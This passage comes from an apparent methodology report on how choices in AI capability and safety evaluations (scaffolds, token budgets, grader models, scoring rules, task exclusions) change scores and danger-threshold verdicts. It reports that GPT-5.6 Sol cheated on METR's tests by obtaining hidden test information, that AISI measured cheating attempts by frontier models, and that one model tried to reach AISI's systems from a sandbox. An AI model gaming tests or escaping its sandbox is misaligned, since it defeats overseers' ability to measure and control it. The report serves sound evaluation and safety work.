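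A tester could easily mistake noise for an improvement, as one result from the same study shows. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first attempted the larger set, its scores under the three harnesses differed by no more than 0.2 points. When the researchers repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

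Some comparisons find large gaps and others almost none, most likely because well-developed scaffolds perform similarly on most models, while an unsuitable or badly connected one scores much lower. The same study cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who starts with a poor set-up therefore has far more room to raise the score than a tester who switches between good set-ups.

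How consistently different scaffolds rank the same models also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reported estimates of this consistency that ranged from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on a hard version of CORE-Bench. The low estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from near zero to 0.58.

### Published scores and plausible prompts

If testers tune their prompts and report the best result, published scores should be high compared with those from other reasonable prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that most of their models had published scores above the median across prompts. They interpret this as a systematic gap of the kind that "prompt hacking" produces, but they stress that a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best in development.

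The default prompts make deliberate selection look less likely. All three BGE models used one instruction for all 11 tasks, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to classify film reviews. The other three models, from different developers, used the same wording on most tasks. If each developer had searched for the prompt that best suited its own model, the prompts would probably have differed more, and the BGE models would probably not have had scores in the lower tail on three tasks.

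The median may also be a low standard. Language models wrote the comparison prompts from short task descriptions, and some are vague. On one task, "Assign a category to this text" gave the KaLM model its worst score, 0.81, against 0.96 for its best prompt. A sensible default prompt could beat the median of such a set even if nobody had picked it for its score. The researchers also tested prompts written by people, but only on the BGE models, and found mostly similar scores. So the published scores tend to exceed what a typical machine-written prompt would give, but the study doesn't establish that developers chose prompts for their scores.

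### Why danger tests need tuning

Tests for dangerous capabilities, unlike rankings, are meant to measure what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. That person would improve the prompts, add tools and pay for more tokens, so evaluators who leave a poor scaffold unchanged to avoid bias will underestimate the risk.

AISI's hacking tests show how large the error can be. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it was about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large token budgets, so keeping the budget fixed understated the rate of progress. For models from the past year, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

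Scaffold changes can matter just as much on an unfamiliar task. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its memory, tools and instructions while it played the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. It scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it could only refine its play under a fixed harness with the same number of actions. These gains came from tuning to each game separately, which would be a flaw in a general benchmark score, but an attacker with a single target could tune a scaffold to it in the same way.

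However, testers who are allowed to tune a scaffold can also choose when to stop. Suppose again that extra safeguards apply to a model that solves half of 100 hacking tasks. The model scores 30% with the first scaffold. The testers fix the way the scaffold reads tool output and get 38%, then improve its summaries and get 44%. They know that the agent still loses some tasks when its responses are cut off, but 44% is below the threshold and the release date is close, so they report it. Every change they made was an improvement and nobody searched for a low score, but they would have fixed the cut-off responses too on a benchmark where they wanted a high score.

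METR (2024) addressed this in guidelines that base the decision to stop elicitation on why runs fail instead of on the score. Evaluators must summarize what went wrong in every run they count as failed. They may accept a remaining failure if, for example, they tried unsuccessfully to fix it during development, or if it persisted after they had dealt with the five biggest sources of failure. The testers in the example could not stop at 44% if cut-off responses were among those five. They would still have to judge which failures reflect the model's real limits, and a team hoping for a low score could be too quick to attribute failures to those limits.

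In its elicitation protocol, AISI asks researchers to start with a baseline and a pilot study, and to report negative results to colleagues as well as positive ones. A record of this work would show roughly how hard a team had tried to elicit a model's capabilities.

### Development and test sets

METR addresses the bias from tuning by choosing a scaffold on development tasks that are separate from its test tasks, as described earlier. Its 2024 procedure already included this separation.

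This works because luck on the development tasks doesn't carry over to new ones. In the earlier example of ten scaffolds of varying quality, the winner's score on separate, similar test tasks would include the 5.4 points of real improvement but not the 1.7 points of bias. Researchers can try as many scaffolds as they like in development without biasing the final score.

The method has drawbacks. Tasks in the development set can't count towards the score, and if the set is small, testers may choose a worse scaffold. If they stop tuning early, the test set accurately measures a weak scaffold, so METR still needs its rule for when elicitation may end. The separation is also lost once testers use the test results to change the set-up. After the test runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, and it sometimes has to repair tasks. These checks are sensible, but raising the token budget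 because of them means using test results to choose the set-up.

### How much of the gain carries over

Automatic tuning systems provide a way to measure how well improvements transfer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had a model study its own failures and edit its harness. They started with a deliberately minimal harness, divided each benchmark into held-in and held-out tasks, and showed the model only its held-in failures. The gains, in percentage points, were:

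| Model | Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Held-in | 7.0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| | Held-out | 21.4 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Held-in | 20.9 | 22.4 | 35.0 |
| | Held-out | 14.3 | 21.2 | 24.4 |
| GLM-5 | Held-in | 9.3 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| | Held-out | 14.2 | 1.5 | 36.7 |

The average gain was 17.9 points on held-in tasks and 16.6 on held-out tasks. More than 90% of the improvement therefore seems to carry over, but the held-out tasks also helped to select the final harness. In each round, the system tested every proposed edit on both sets. It accepted an edit only if the number of passes didn't fall on either set and rose on at least one, then merged the accepted edits into the next version.

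The held-out tasks were therefore a validation set, which testers use repeatedly to choose between versions, and no untouched test set remained. An edit that scored well on the held-out tasks by chance was more likely to be kept, and the researchers reported the final harness's score on those same tasks. The harness's improvement on both sets in all nine cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule rejected edits that lowered either score.

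Selection can't explain the largest gains. GLM-5 went from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out AppWorld tasks, a gain many times larger than the noise on a set of that size. The smallest gain, 1.5 points for GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, is one extra success in 66 attempts. Most of the improvement is probably real, but part of it may come from adding standard features that the minimal harness lacked.

Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test with a different tuning system. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing the harness, and 34 held-out test tasks. The test score rose 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same for GPT-5.4 and fell 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so the average gain was zero. With 34 test tasks and two runs, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of several points for any one model, and 10 validation tasks are very few for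 choosing a harness. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a basic shell may already be enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

Other studies fall between these two. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 and then froze it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 8 points higher with the frozen harness than with a basic one on the tuning tasks, and 3.4 points higher on held-out tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), the final test score was below the best validation score in 115 of 162 tuning runs. Selecting on validation scores would produce this pattern, but so would harder test tasks, and the researchers could not separate the two causes.

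Even an untouched test set can overstate how general an improvement is if it comes from the same benchmark as the tuning tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes large gains on both the tuning and test tasks of ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. The gains came partly from knowledge of ALFWorld that a stronger model had written into the harness. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a tuned harness on three new text-classification benchmarks. With one attempt per question, the harness gave small gains on two of them. With 64 attempts per question, the share of questions that the model got right at least once was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original harness.

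## Changes to scoring rules and grader models

Rescoring takes little effort, so a tester can see the results of several scoring rules before choosing one. Those results can differ greatly, and the difference comes mostly from the rules rather than luck, because the attempts being scored are the same.

### What can change in each kind of grader

Test code applies fixed conditions to every attempt. A tester can loosen them by allowing a wider tolerance on a number (as Anthropic did for CORE-Bench), giving a slow program more time, or accepting an answer that passes most of the tests instead of all. The code may also enforce conditions that nobody told the model about. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, doesn't give the function name that its tests call, so a correct program with a different name can fail. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) gave a small open model,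 Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, up to 128 attempts at each exercise. It solved an estimated 12.45% of the exercises at least once with the original instructions and 79.38% when Fetanat supplied the names. The model wrote new answers for the second figure, but the missing names probably account for most of the increase.

When people grade work that has no single correct answer, the tester can change the rubric (the written criteria), the pass mark, the number of graders or the way they settle disagreements. In one of METR's tests from November 2026, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With a lower pass mark, such as "useful after a day's editing", some might have passed. Human graders can also become stricter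 or more lenient while the rubric stays the same, especially if they know which model did the work.

Researchers usually call a language model that grades answers a "judge". The tester picks the judge model, writes its prompt, and chooses how much of the agent's work to give it and whether to add a reference answer. If the judge gives marks out of ten, lowering the pass mark from seven to six turns some failures into passes.

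Every grader also needs a rule for attempts that end in an error or a refusal. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 10. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 67% if the tester leaves them out. The lower figure is more relevant to a customer, who still needs the refused tasks done. It may be misleading on a dangerous-capability test, because the model might be able to do a refused task for someone who gets around the refusal. Errors can also come from the judge. If the harness treats an unreadable verdict as a failure, a change in the judge's formatting can lower the score.

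### The score from a fallible grader

Suppose that a share p of an agent's attempts truly succeed. The grader's sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. The score is then

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With p at 30%, sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95%, the grader passes 27% of all attempts correctly and 3.5% by mistake, for a score of 30.5%. This is close to the true 30% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the tester then drops a requirement from the rubric and specificity falls to 85%, mistaken passes rise to 10.5% of attempts and the score rises to 37.5%, even though the model being tested hasn't changed.

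The effect is largest for weak models, since they produce the most failures for the grader to pass by mistake. With sensitivity still at 90%, the scores are:

| True success rate | Score at 95% specificity | Score at 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 18.8% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The more lenient grader doubles the weakest model's score and barely changes the strongest one's, so it makes the models look more alike. Although it is the worse grader, it also happens to give exactly the right score for the model at 60%.

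A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

p = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the score of 37.5%, this gives (0.375 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1), which is 30%. The error rates have to be estimated from a sample of attempts that people have checked, which adds uncertainty. If the sample contains 100 true failures, the specificity estimate has a standard error of about 3.6 points, which alone contributes about 3.3 points of standard error to the corrected score.

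The error rates also depend on the answers being graded. A judge may catch one model's typical mistakes and miss another's, so a correction estimated on an old model may be wrong for a new one. An agent that exploits a flaw in the grader can reduce the grader's specificity on that task almost to zero.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release on its standard suite of software tasks, but got no usable result because the model cheated. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, for example, it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

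METR's normal procedure is to flag suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. METR calculated the 50% time horizon with three treatments of the runs in which it had found cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
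| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

For a person working 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks and 11,400 hours is about five and a half years.

The estimates differ so much because METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test a model this capable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026). If the model fails a fair number of long tasks, the fitted curve falls to 50% within the range of the data. If those failures are counted as successes, the curve is still above 50% at the longest tasks, so the 50% point has to be extrapolated. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide.

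A tester could defend counting a cheating run as a failure, counting it as a success or leaving it out. An agent that cheats hasn't done the task as set, so counting the run as a failure makes sense. But the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly and taken a shortcut instead, in which case the rule understates its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do, although getting around a test environment is also a skill that matters for some risks. Leaving the runs out works only if the agent would have done about as well on the missing tasks as on other tasks of the same length. If p is the share of tasks the agent could solve honestly, failing every cheating run lowers the grader's sensitivity and passing every one lowers its specificity.

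METR had its standard scoring rule before it saw these results, so it didn't choose the 11.3-hour figure after comparing the alternatives. It still declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement, because the result depended too heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and 270 hours was far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. The 11.3-hour figure could also be too high if METR missed some cheating, since a run with undetected cheating counts as a success. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt could have changed the time horizon under the same scoring rule.

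The choice of rule also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026) pointed out that at 11.3 hours the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. Under either of the other treatments, GPT-5.6 Sol's point estimate would be far higher than 16 hours.

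METR therefore based its safety conclusion instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information.

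METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes results on tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America. Longer tasks should make long horizons easier to measure, but testers still have to decide how to score an agent that cheats.

### Deciding which runs are cheating

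AISI defines cheating more broadly than METR. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that is meant as a shortcut to the goal, even if it fails. On AISI's hacking tasks, detected attempts ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). A scoring rule would change the results of fewer runs than these, since a run with an unsuccessful attempt may fail under any rule.

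AISI found these attempts with a language model that read the record of each run. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The test is important because a monitor revised only to reduce false alarms will tend to miss more real cheating. But the test covers only known kinds of cheating, and AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. Its staff also read transcripts before publishing any capability result. AISI knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports, though some may have gone unnoticed.

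Some cases are hard to classify even after a reviewer has found them. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they described the action as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. If the instructions were unclear, a strict reviewer will mark the run as a failure and a lenient one will accept it.

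A few scoring decisions can determine whether a model crosses a danger threshold. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. It passes 56, but reviewers find that it looked up a published solution in nine of those runs. Counting the nine as failures gives 47%, below the threshold. Excluding them gives 47 of 91, or 52%, above it. The tester would do better to block access to the solutions and rerun the nine tasks, which would show whether the model can solve them without help. If the model finds a new loophole each time, the reruns could take longer than the release schedule allows.

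### When the judge changes

A score can also change because the company that supplies the judge has updated it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied this problem in products whose developers use a judge to monitor quality. When the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has become stricter, and the score alone can't show which.

Li measured how two real grader changes affected scores for 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries. The two sets had nine kinds of rating in total, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average on eight of the nine by 0.02 to 0.07. Keeping the same model but telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work, and to choose the lower mark when in doubt, reduced the average on eight of the nine by 0.04 to 0.23. The stricter prompt left only 26% of the individual marks for overall summary quality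 unchanged.

Li tells the two explanations apart with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already rated. The current judge repeatedly rescores these items. A worse product can't affect them, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings changes, the judge must have changed.

The gap varies by chance, and a tester who checks it often enough will eventually see something that looks like a change. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new anchor score at the usual 5% level, gave a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed. This is the same problem as stopping when the score looks right. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. If the claim is true, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 times the starting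 stake is at most 1%. With five ratings and a bet in each direction, there are ten bettors, so the chance that any of them ever reaches that amount is at most 10%, however often the tester looks. The method gave false alarms in about 3% of the simulated streams.

The method needs a fairly large anchor set. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five items, it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 streams of each type.

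The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could make a healthy product look worse. With the larger anchor set, and a rule that waited up to 300 items for the anchors before attributing a change to the product, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and all 120 streams of summaries. The product had also got worse in half of these streams. In those cases the method reports only the change in the judge, so the tester has to measure the product again with a judge whose behaviour is known.

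Benchmarks have the same problem when a developer compares a new model's score with a score that an earlier judge gave an older model. If the developer kept the older model's outputs, the easiest solution is to rescore them with the current judge. An anchor set is useful when those outputs are gone or the tester wants to know which judge agrees more closely with human graders.

### Broken code with a high score

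A judge can also give nearly the same score when the answers have become much worse. Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions with further training, one rewarded when its code passed tests on being run and the other when a judge approved its answers. The models attempted 421 coding problems, and a larger Qwen model judged the answers without running the code.

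In the original run, 0.4% of each model's answers were empty or not valid Python. When Fetanat generated new answers from the released model files, the base model's rate was still 0.4%, but the trained versions' rates rose to 63% and 67%. Most of the invalid answers had an extra or mismatched closing bracket. Yet for the version trained with a judge, the estimated chance that the judge would approve at least one of 32 answers to a problem fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%.

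The judge approved 61% of that version's invalid answers, so its specificity on broken code was only 39%. Allowing many attempts made the problem worse, because one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved. Even a grader with 95% specificity would pass at least one of 128 wrong answers 99.9% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Fetanat scored the same new answers in several ways, allowing 128 attempts per problem:

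| Model | Answers that are valid Python | Solved, by judge | Solved, by judge and syntax check | Solved, by execution tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Trained with execution tests | 37.0% | 95.3% | 66.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained with a judge | 33.1% | 96.4% | 66.5% | 28.3% |

A tester could therefore use the same answers to report 96%, 67% or 28% for the last model. The execution figure is also inaccurate, and probably too low for all three models, because those tests include the MBPP exercises with missing function names. It still separates the base model from the damaged ones, whereas the judge's scores for all three are almost equal.

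This was a single incident, and the two damaged versions came from the same release process. Fetanat could not find the cause because the records of the original model files and settings were incomplete. The judge scored the old and new answers in separate runs, so a change in the judge's behaviour may also have affected the small fall in the score. The comparison in the table avoids that problem by using one set of answers. In a separate check, Fetanat added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of the base model's answers, and the judge's score with 32 attempts changed by at most 0.24 points.

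### How often the choice of settings leads to a wrong conclusion

Social scientists use language models to label large amounts of text, much as AI testers use grader models. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a false conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the reference labels.

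Baumann and colleagues distinguish the risk of an accidental error from the opportunity for a deliberate one. They define the risk as the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion when a researcher picks a reasonable combination of model and prompt at random. This risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk varied from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some settings. It approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance.

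The opportunity for deliberate manipulation is much greater, because a researcher needs only one combination that produces the desired result. At least one combination gave a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so careful prompting alone gives little protection. A researcher who can also switch models has many ways to get the desired result.

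These percentages don't carry over directly to AI evaluations. Many of the errors came from small effects moving across a significance threshold, whereas a benchmark score is an average that changes gradually. The closest equivalent is a claim that one model beats another by a point or two, or that a model is just below a danger threshold. The study also supports having people check some labels. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the false positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction.

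### Rules written after the behaviour

Testers can reasonably reply that they can't write a rule for behaviour nobody has imagined. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. It would be unreasonable to expect testers to have written a scoring rule for this in advance, or to count such a run as a success because no rule forbade it.

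A general rule can still cover many cases that nobody anticipated. METR's practice of counting runs with cheating as failures applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though METR could not have listed every method of cheating beforehand. Evaluators must still decide later whether a particular action falls under the rule, and whether the score is meaningful once the rule is applied. These decisions can be biased even when the rule is sound, for instance if a team searches for cheating only when a score is surprisingly high.

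A tester who makes or reinterprets a rule after seeing results, or corrects a plain grading error, should tell readers and explain what prompted the change. Readers also need the score under the old rule and under any other reasonable treatment, with an interval for each. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol does most of this in one paragraph. It doesn't give the number of runs that METR marked as cheating, which would help readers judge how much the results depended on a few long tasks.

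The tester should apply the new rule to every model in the comparison, including older ones whose outputs are stored, and search their runs just as thoroughly. It helps if the people who classify the runs don't know which model produced them or how their decisions affect the score. If a model judges the answers, the tester should report the exact judge model and prompt, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a human-checked sample of the new model's answers. Fetanat recommends keeping the answers, the judge's inputs and verdicts, the generation settings and checksums (short codes that identify the exact model files), which would let a verifier rescore the run.

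If reasonable scoring rules give very different scores, the tester should publish the range without choosing a headline figure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest.

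## Changes to which tasks count and how results are combined

A tester can change a score without altering the verdict on any attempt, by removing tasks or runs, adding new ones, or combining the verdicts differently. Removing tasks or runs and recombining verdicts require only stored results, as rescoring does.

### Why tasks and runs leave a score

Some tasks never work on the tester's machines, for example because a test needs a network connection that the harness blocks or because the task calls for software versions that no longer install together. Other tasks run but grade answers wrongly. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI auditor to search 168 benchmarks for such flaws. In MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, it found a flawed question about a fresco that Fra Angelico painted for a convent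 in Florence. The answer key says the work was made for a royal palace, so the correct answer is marked wrong. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, one task asks for three researchers but the test checks only two of the names, so a partly wrong list can pass.

Testers also drop tasks whose solutions may have leaked into a model's training data. Leaks are hard to prove, because a model passes whether it memorized the answer or worked it out. A run can also end without a result when a container crashes or the service hosting the model returns errors. The tester then has to restart the run, count it as a failure or leave it out.

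The effect of leaving tasks out depends on how many there are and how the agent would have done on them. Suppose that a share e of the tasks is missing. The agent passes a share a of the remaining tasks and would have passed a share b of the missing ones. Then

reported score − full score = e × (a − b)

The exclusion does little harm if e is small or if the missing tasks are about as hard for the agent as the rest.

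### Sixteen missing tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI scores models on 484. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the other 16 do not run reliably on Epoch's infrastructure, typically because their tests need network access or their software versions conflict. Epoch also changed the list of tests for one task it kept. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar exclusions, using 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respectively. Anthropic later fixed the problems and now uses all 500.

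With 16 tasks missing, e is 3.2%. The difference between a and b can't exceed 100 percentage points, so the exclusion can't change a score by more than 3.2 points. A model would have to pass all 484 remaining tasks and fail all 16 missing ones to reach that limit. The limit is tighter for lower scores. A model that passes 75% of the 484 tasks would score between 72.6% and 75.8% on the full set, so its reported score is at most 2.4 points too high.

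Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller, because at least one run on the public leaderboard for simple agents had solved 11 of the 16. A future model that solved everything except the other five would score 100% on the 484 remaining tasks, instead of 99% on all 500. Epoch also checked GPT-5 Mini's leaderboard result, which was 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would be 59.8% without the 16. GPT-5 Mini must therefore have solved about ten of the 16, a success rate close to its rate on the rest.

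The same calculation gives a limit of 4.6 points for a score on 477 tasks and 2.2 points for one on 489. Comparisons between developers are less certain than either score alone. If two models each scored 75%, the first on 477 tasks and the second on 489, the second could be up to 4 points ahead on the full set or nearly 3 points behind. Readers can work out these limits from the number of missing tasks, without knowing why the developer dropped them. The limits don't account for flawed tasks that remain in the benchmark, which may matter more. Epoch has estimated that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks contain errors.

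### Exclusions that depend on results

Testers can find tasks that won't run by trying each task's reference solution before any model attempts the task. If they exclude tasks at that point, the models' results can't affect which ones they remove. Bias arises when testers use results to decide which tasks to inspect or remove.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound and the agent solves half. Another ten have tests that reject correct work, and the last ten have tests that accept anything. The score depends on which flaws the testers find:

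| Tasks removed | Passes | Tasks left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| The ten that reject correct work | 50 | 90 | 56% |
| The ten that accept anything | 40 | 90 | 44% |
| All twenty | 40 | 80 | 50% |

Testers who read only the failures will find and remove the tasks that reject correct work, and they will report 56%. On a dangerous-capability test, testers who read only the successes will remove the tasks that accept any answer and report 44%. In both cases every task they removed was broken, so a reviewer who checked their list of exclusions would find no mistakes in it.

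Standard advice can encourage this one-sided search. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that when no attempt passes a task, testers suspect a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. The advice is sound, but testers also need to check tasks that every attempt passes.

Restarting individual runs causes the same bias. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs. If testers restart one in five of its failures because something looked wrong with the infrastructure, but none of its successes, its expected score rises to 55%, even if the suspected problems had no effect on the results.

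Crashes can also distort a score even when nobody is choosing between results. Suppose an agent solves 80% of 50 short tasks and 40% of 50 long ones, so its true score is 60%. Long runs have more time to crash, and ten of them do. If the testers leave those ten out, the score is about 62%, because fewer long tasks remain. If they count them as failures, it is 56%. Restarting the ten runs gives 60% on average, if the agent didn't cause the crashes. If it did, perhaps by filling the disk, the crashes are real failures and 56% is the right score.

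Benchmark builders sometimes select tasks based on results openly and with good reason. *Counsel* (2026) describes a dataset for testing the models that grade agents. Some of its data-analysis tasks had vague instructions, so the researchers ran agents based on o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and discarded any task on which fewer than half the attempts were correct. They acknowledge that this favours easier tasks, but consider it acceptable because they are measuring graders. In a test of agents, the same rule would remove difficult tasks along with vague ones and raise the scores, probably most for the two models whose results were used to filter the tasks.

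Removing the tasks that one model finds easy puts that model at a disadvantage. *OmniStepBench* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B three times on each candidate single-step task and dropped those it solved every time. Suppose a filtering model solves half the candidate tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, averaging 60%. It solves a task in the easier half three times in a row with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so the filter removes most of that half. The model's average on the remaining tasks is about 43%. Another model that also averages 60%, but whose strengths are unrelated to the filtering model's, would still score 60%. Real models tend to find the same tasks hard, so the gap would usually be smaller.

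*APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them for the results to separate the models. The paper ranked groups of tasks by the average scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and built the benchmark from the ten hardest groups. Low scores are partly bad luck, so the same three models should score slightly higher if they are run again on the chosen tasks. The selection could still favor a fourth model, because the tasks were chosen for being particularly hard for those three. The benchmark also excludes 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, so its score doesn't measure that ability.

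### Removing flawed tasks from a leaderboard

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 34,285 tasks and found major flaws, which they define as making a task unsolvable, in 25.7%. Another 15.1% had only minor flaws, which enough expertise could overcome. Major flaws were least common in mathematics, at 13.2% of tasks, and most common in safety benchmarks, at 42.2%. Testers therefore have the most opportunity to justify excluding tasks from safety benchmarks, where developers usually want a low count of violations. When people reviewed 56 of the major flaws the auditor had reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%.

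The researchers then recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks flagged by an audit that also read the records of agents' runs. Removing the tasks with major flaws raised the two leading entries' scores from 79.2% to 84.1%, and removing all flagged tasks raised them to 90.8%. Scores for the other entries in the recalculated top 15 rose by similar amounts. Reading the runs could lead an auditor to look for excuses for failures, but the researchers tested for this and concluded that agents' failures had not driven the extra findings.

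The top three entries kept their places under both rules, but the order below them depended on which rule was used. Warp, a commercial coding agent originally ranked 11th, rose to fourth when all flagged tasks were removed and fell to 15th when only tasks with major flaws were removed. A company in Warp's position could choose the broader rule, cite the audit as independent evidence and advertise fourth place.

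These changes in rank probably mean little, because the entries originally in fifth to 15th place were all within two points of one another. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that the scores of neighbouring agents in the benchmark's top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did. The rise of 5 to 13 points in scores matters more, especially if a developer compares its own score on the cleaned set with a rival's score on the original one.

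Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that developers could inflate their scores by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude. They therefore published the evidence for every finding and the effect of each exclusion rule, but did not release a cleaned leaderboard. Testers can also drop an entire benchmark. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally because its grading was unreliable, and the audit independently flagged both tasks that OpenAI gave as examples. Even when a developer has good grounds for dropping a benchmark, it might find them sooner if its models rank badly.

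Some disagreements between scores come from reducing each attempt to a pass or a fail. Dong and colleagues found that contest scores on ALE-Bench, a programming benchmark, separated the top ten agents. When the researchers recorded only whether each run beat the median human, all ten tied, although nearly half the runs passed. Pass-or-fail scoring hides how far above the median each result was. A tester would prefer the contest scores to show a narrow lead, or the pass-or-fail scores to claim parity with the leader.

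### Time Horizon 1.1

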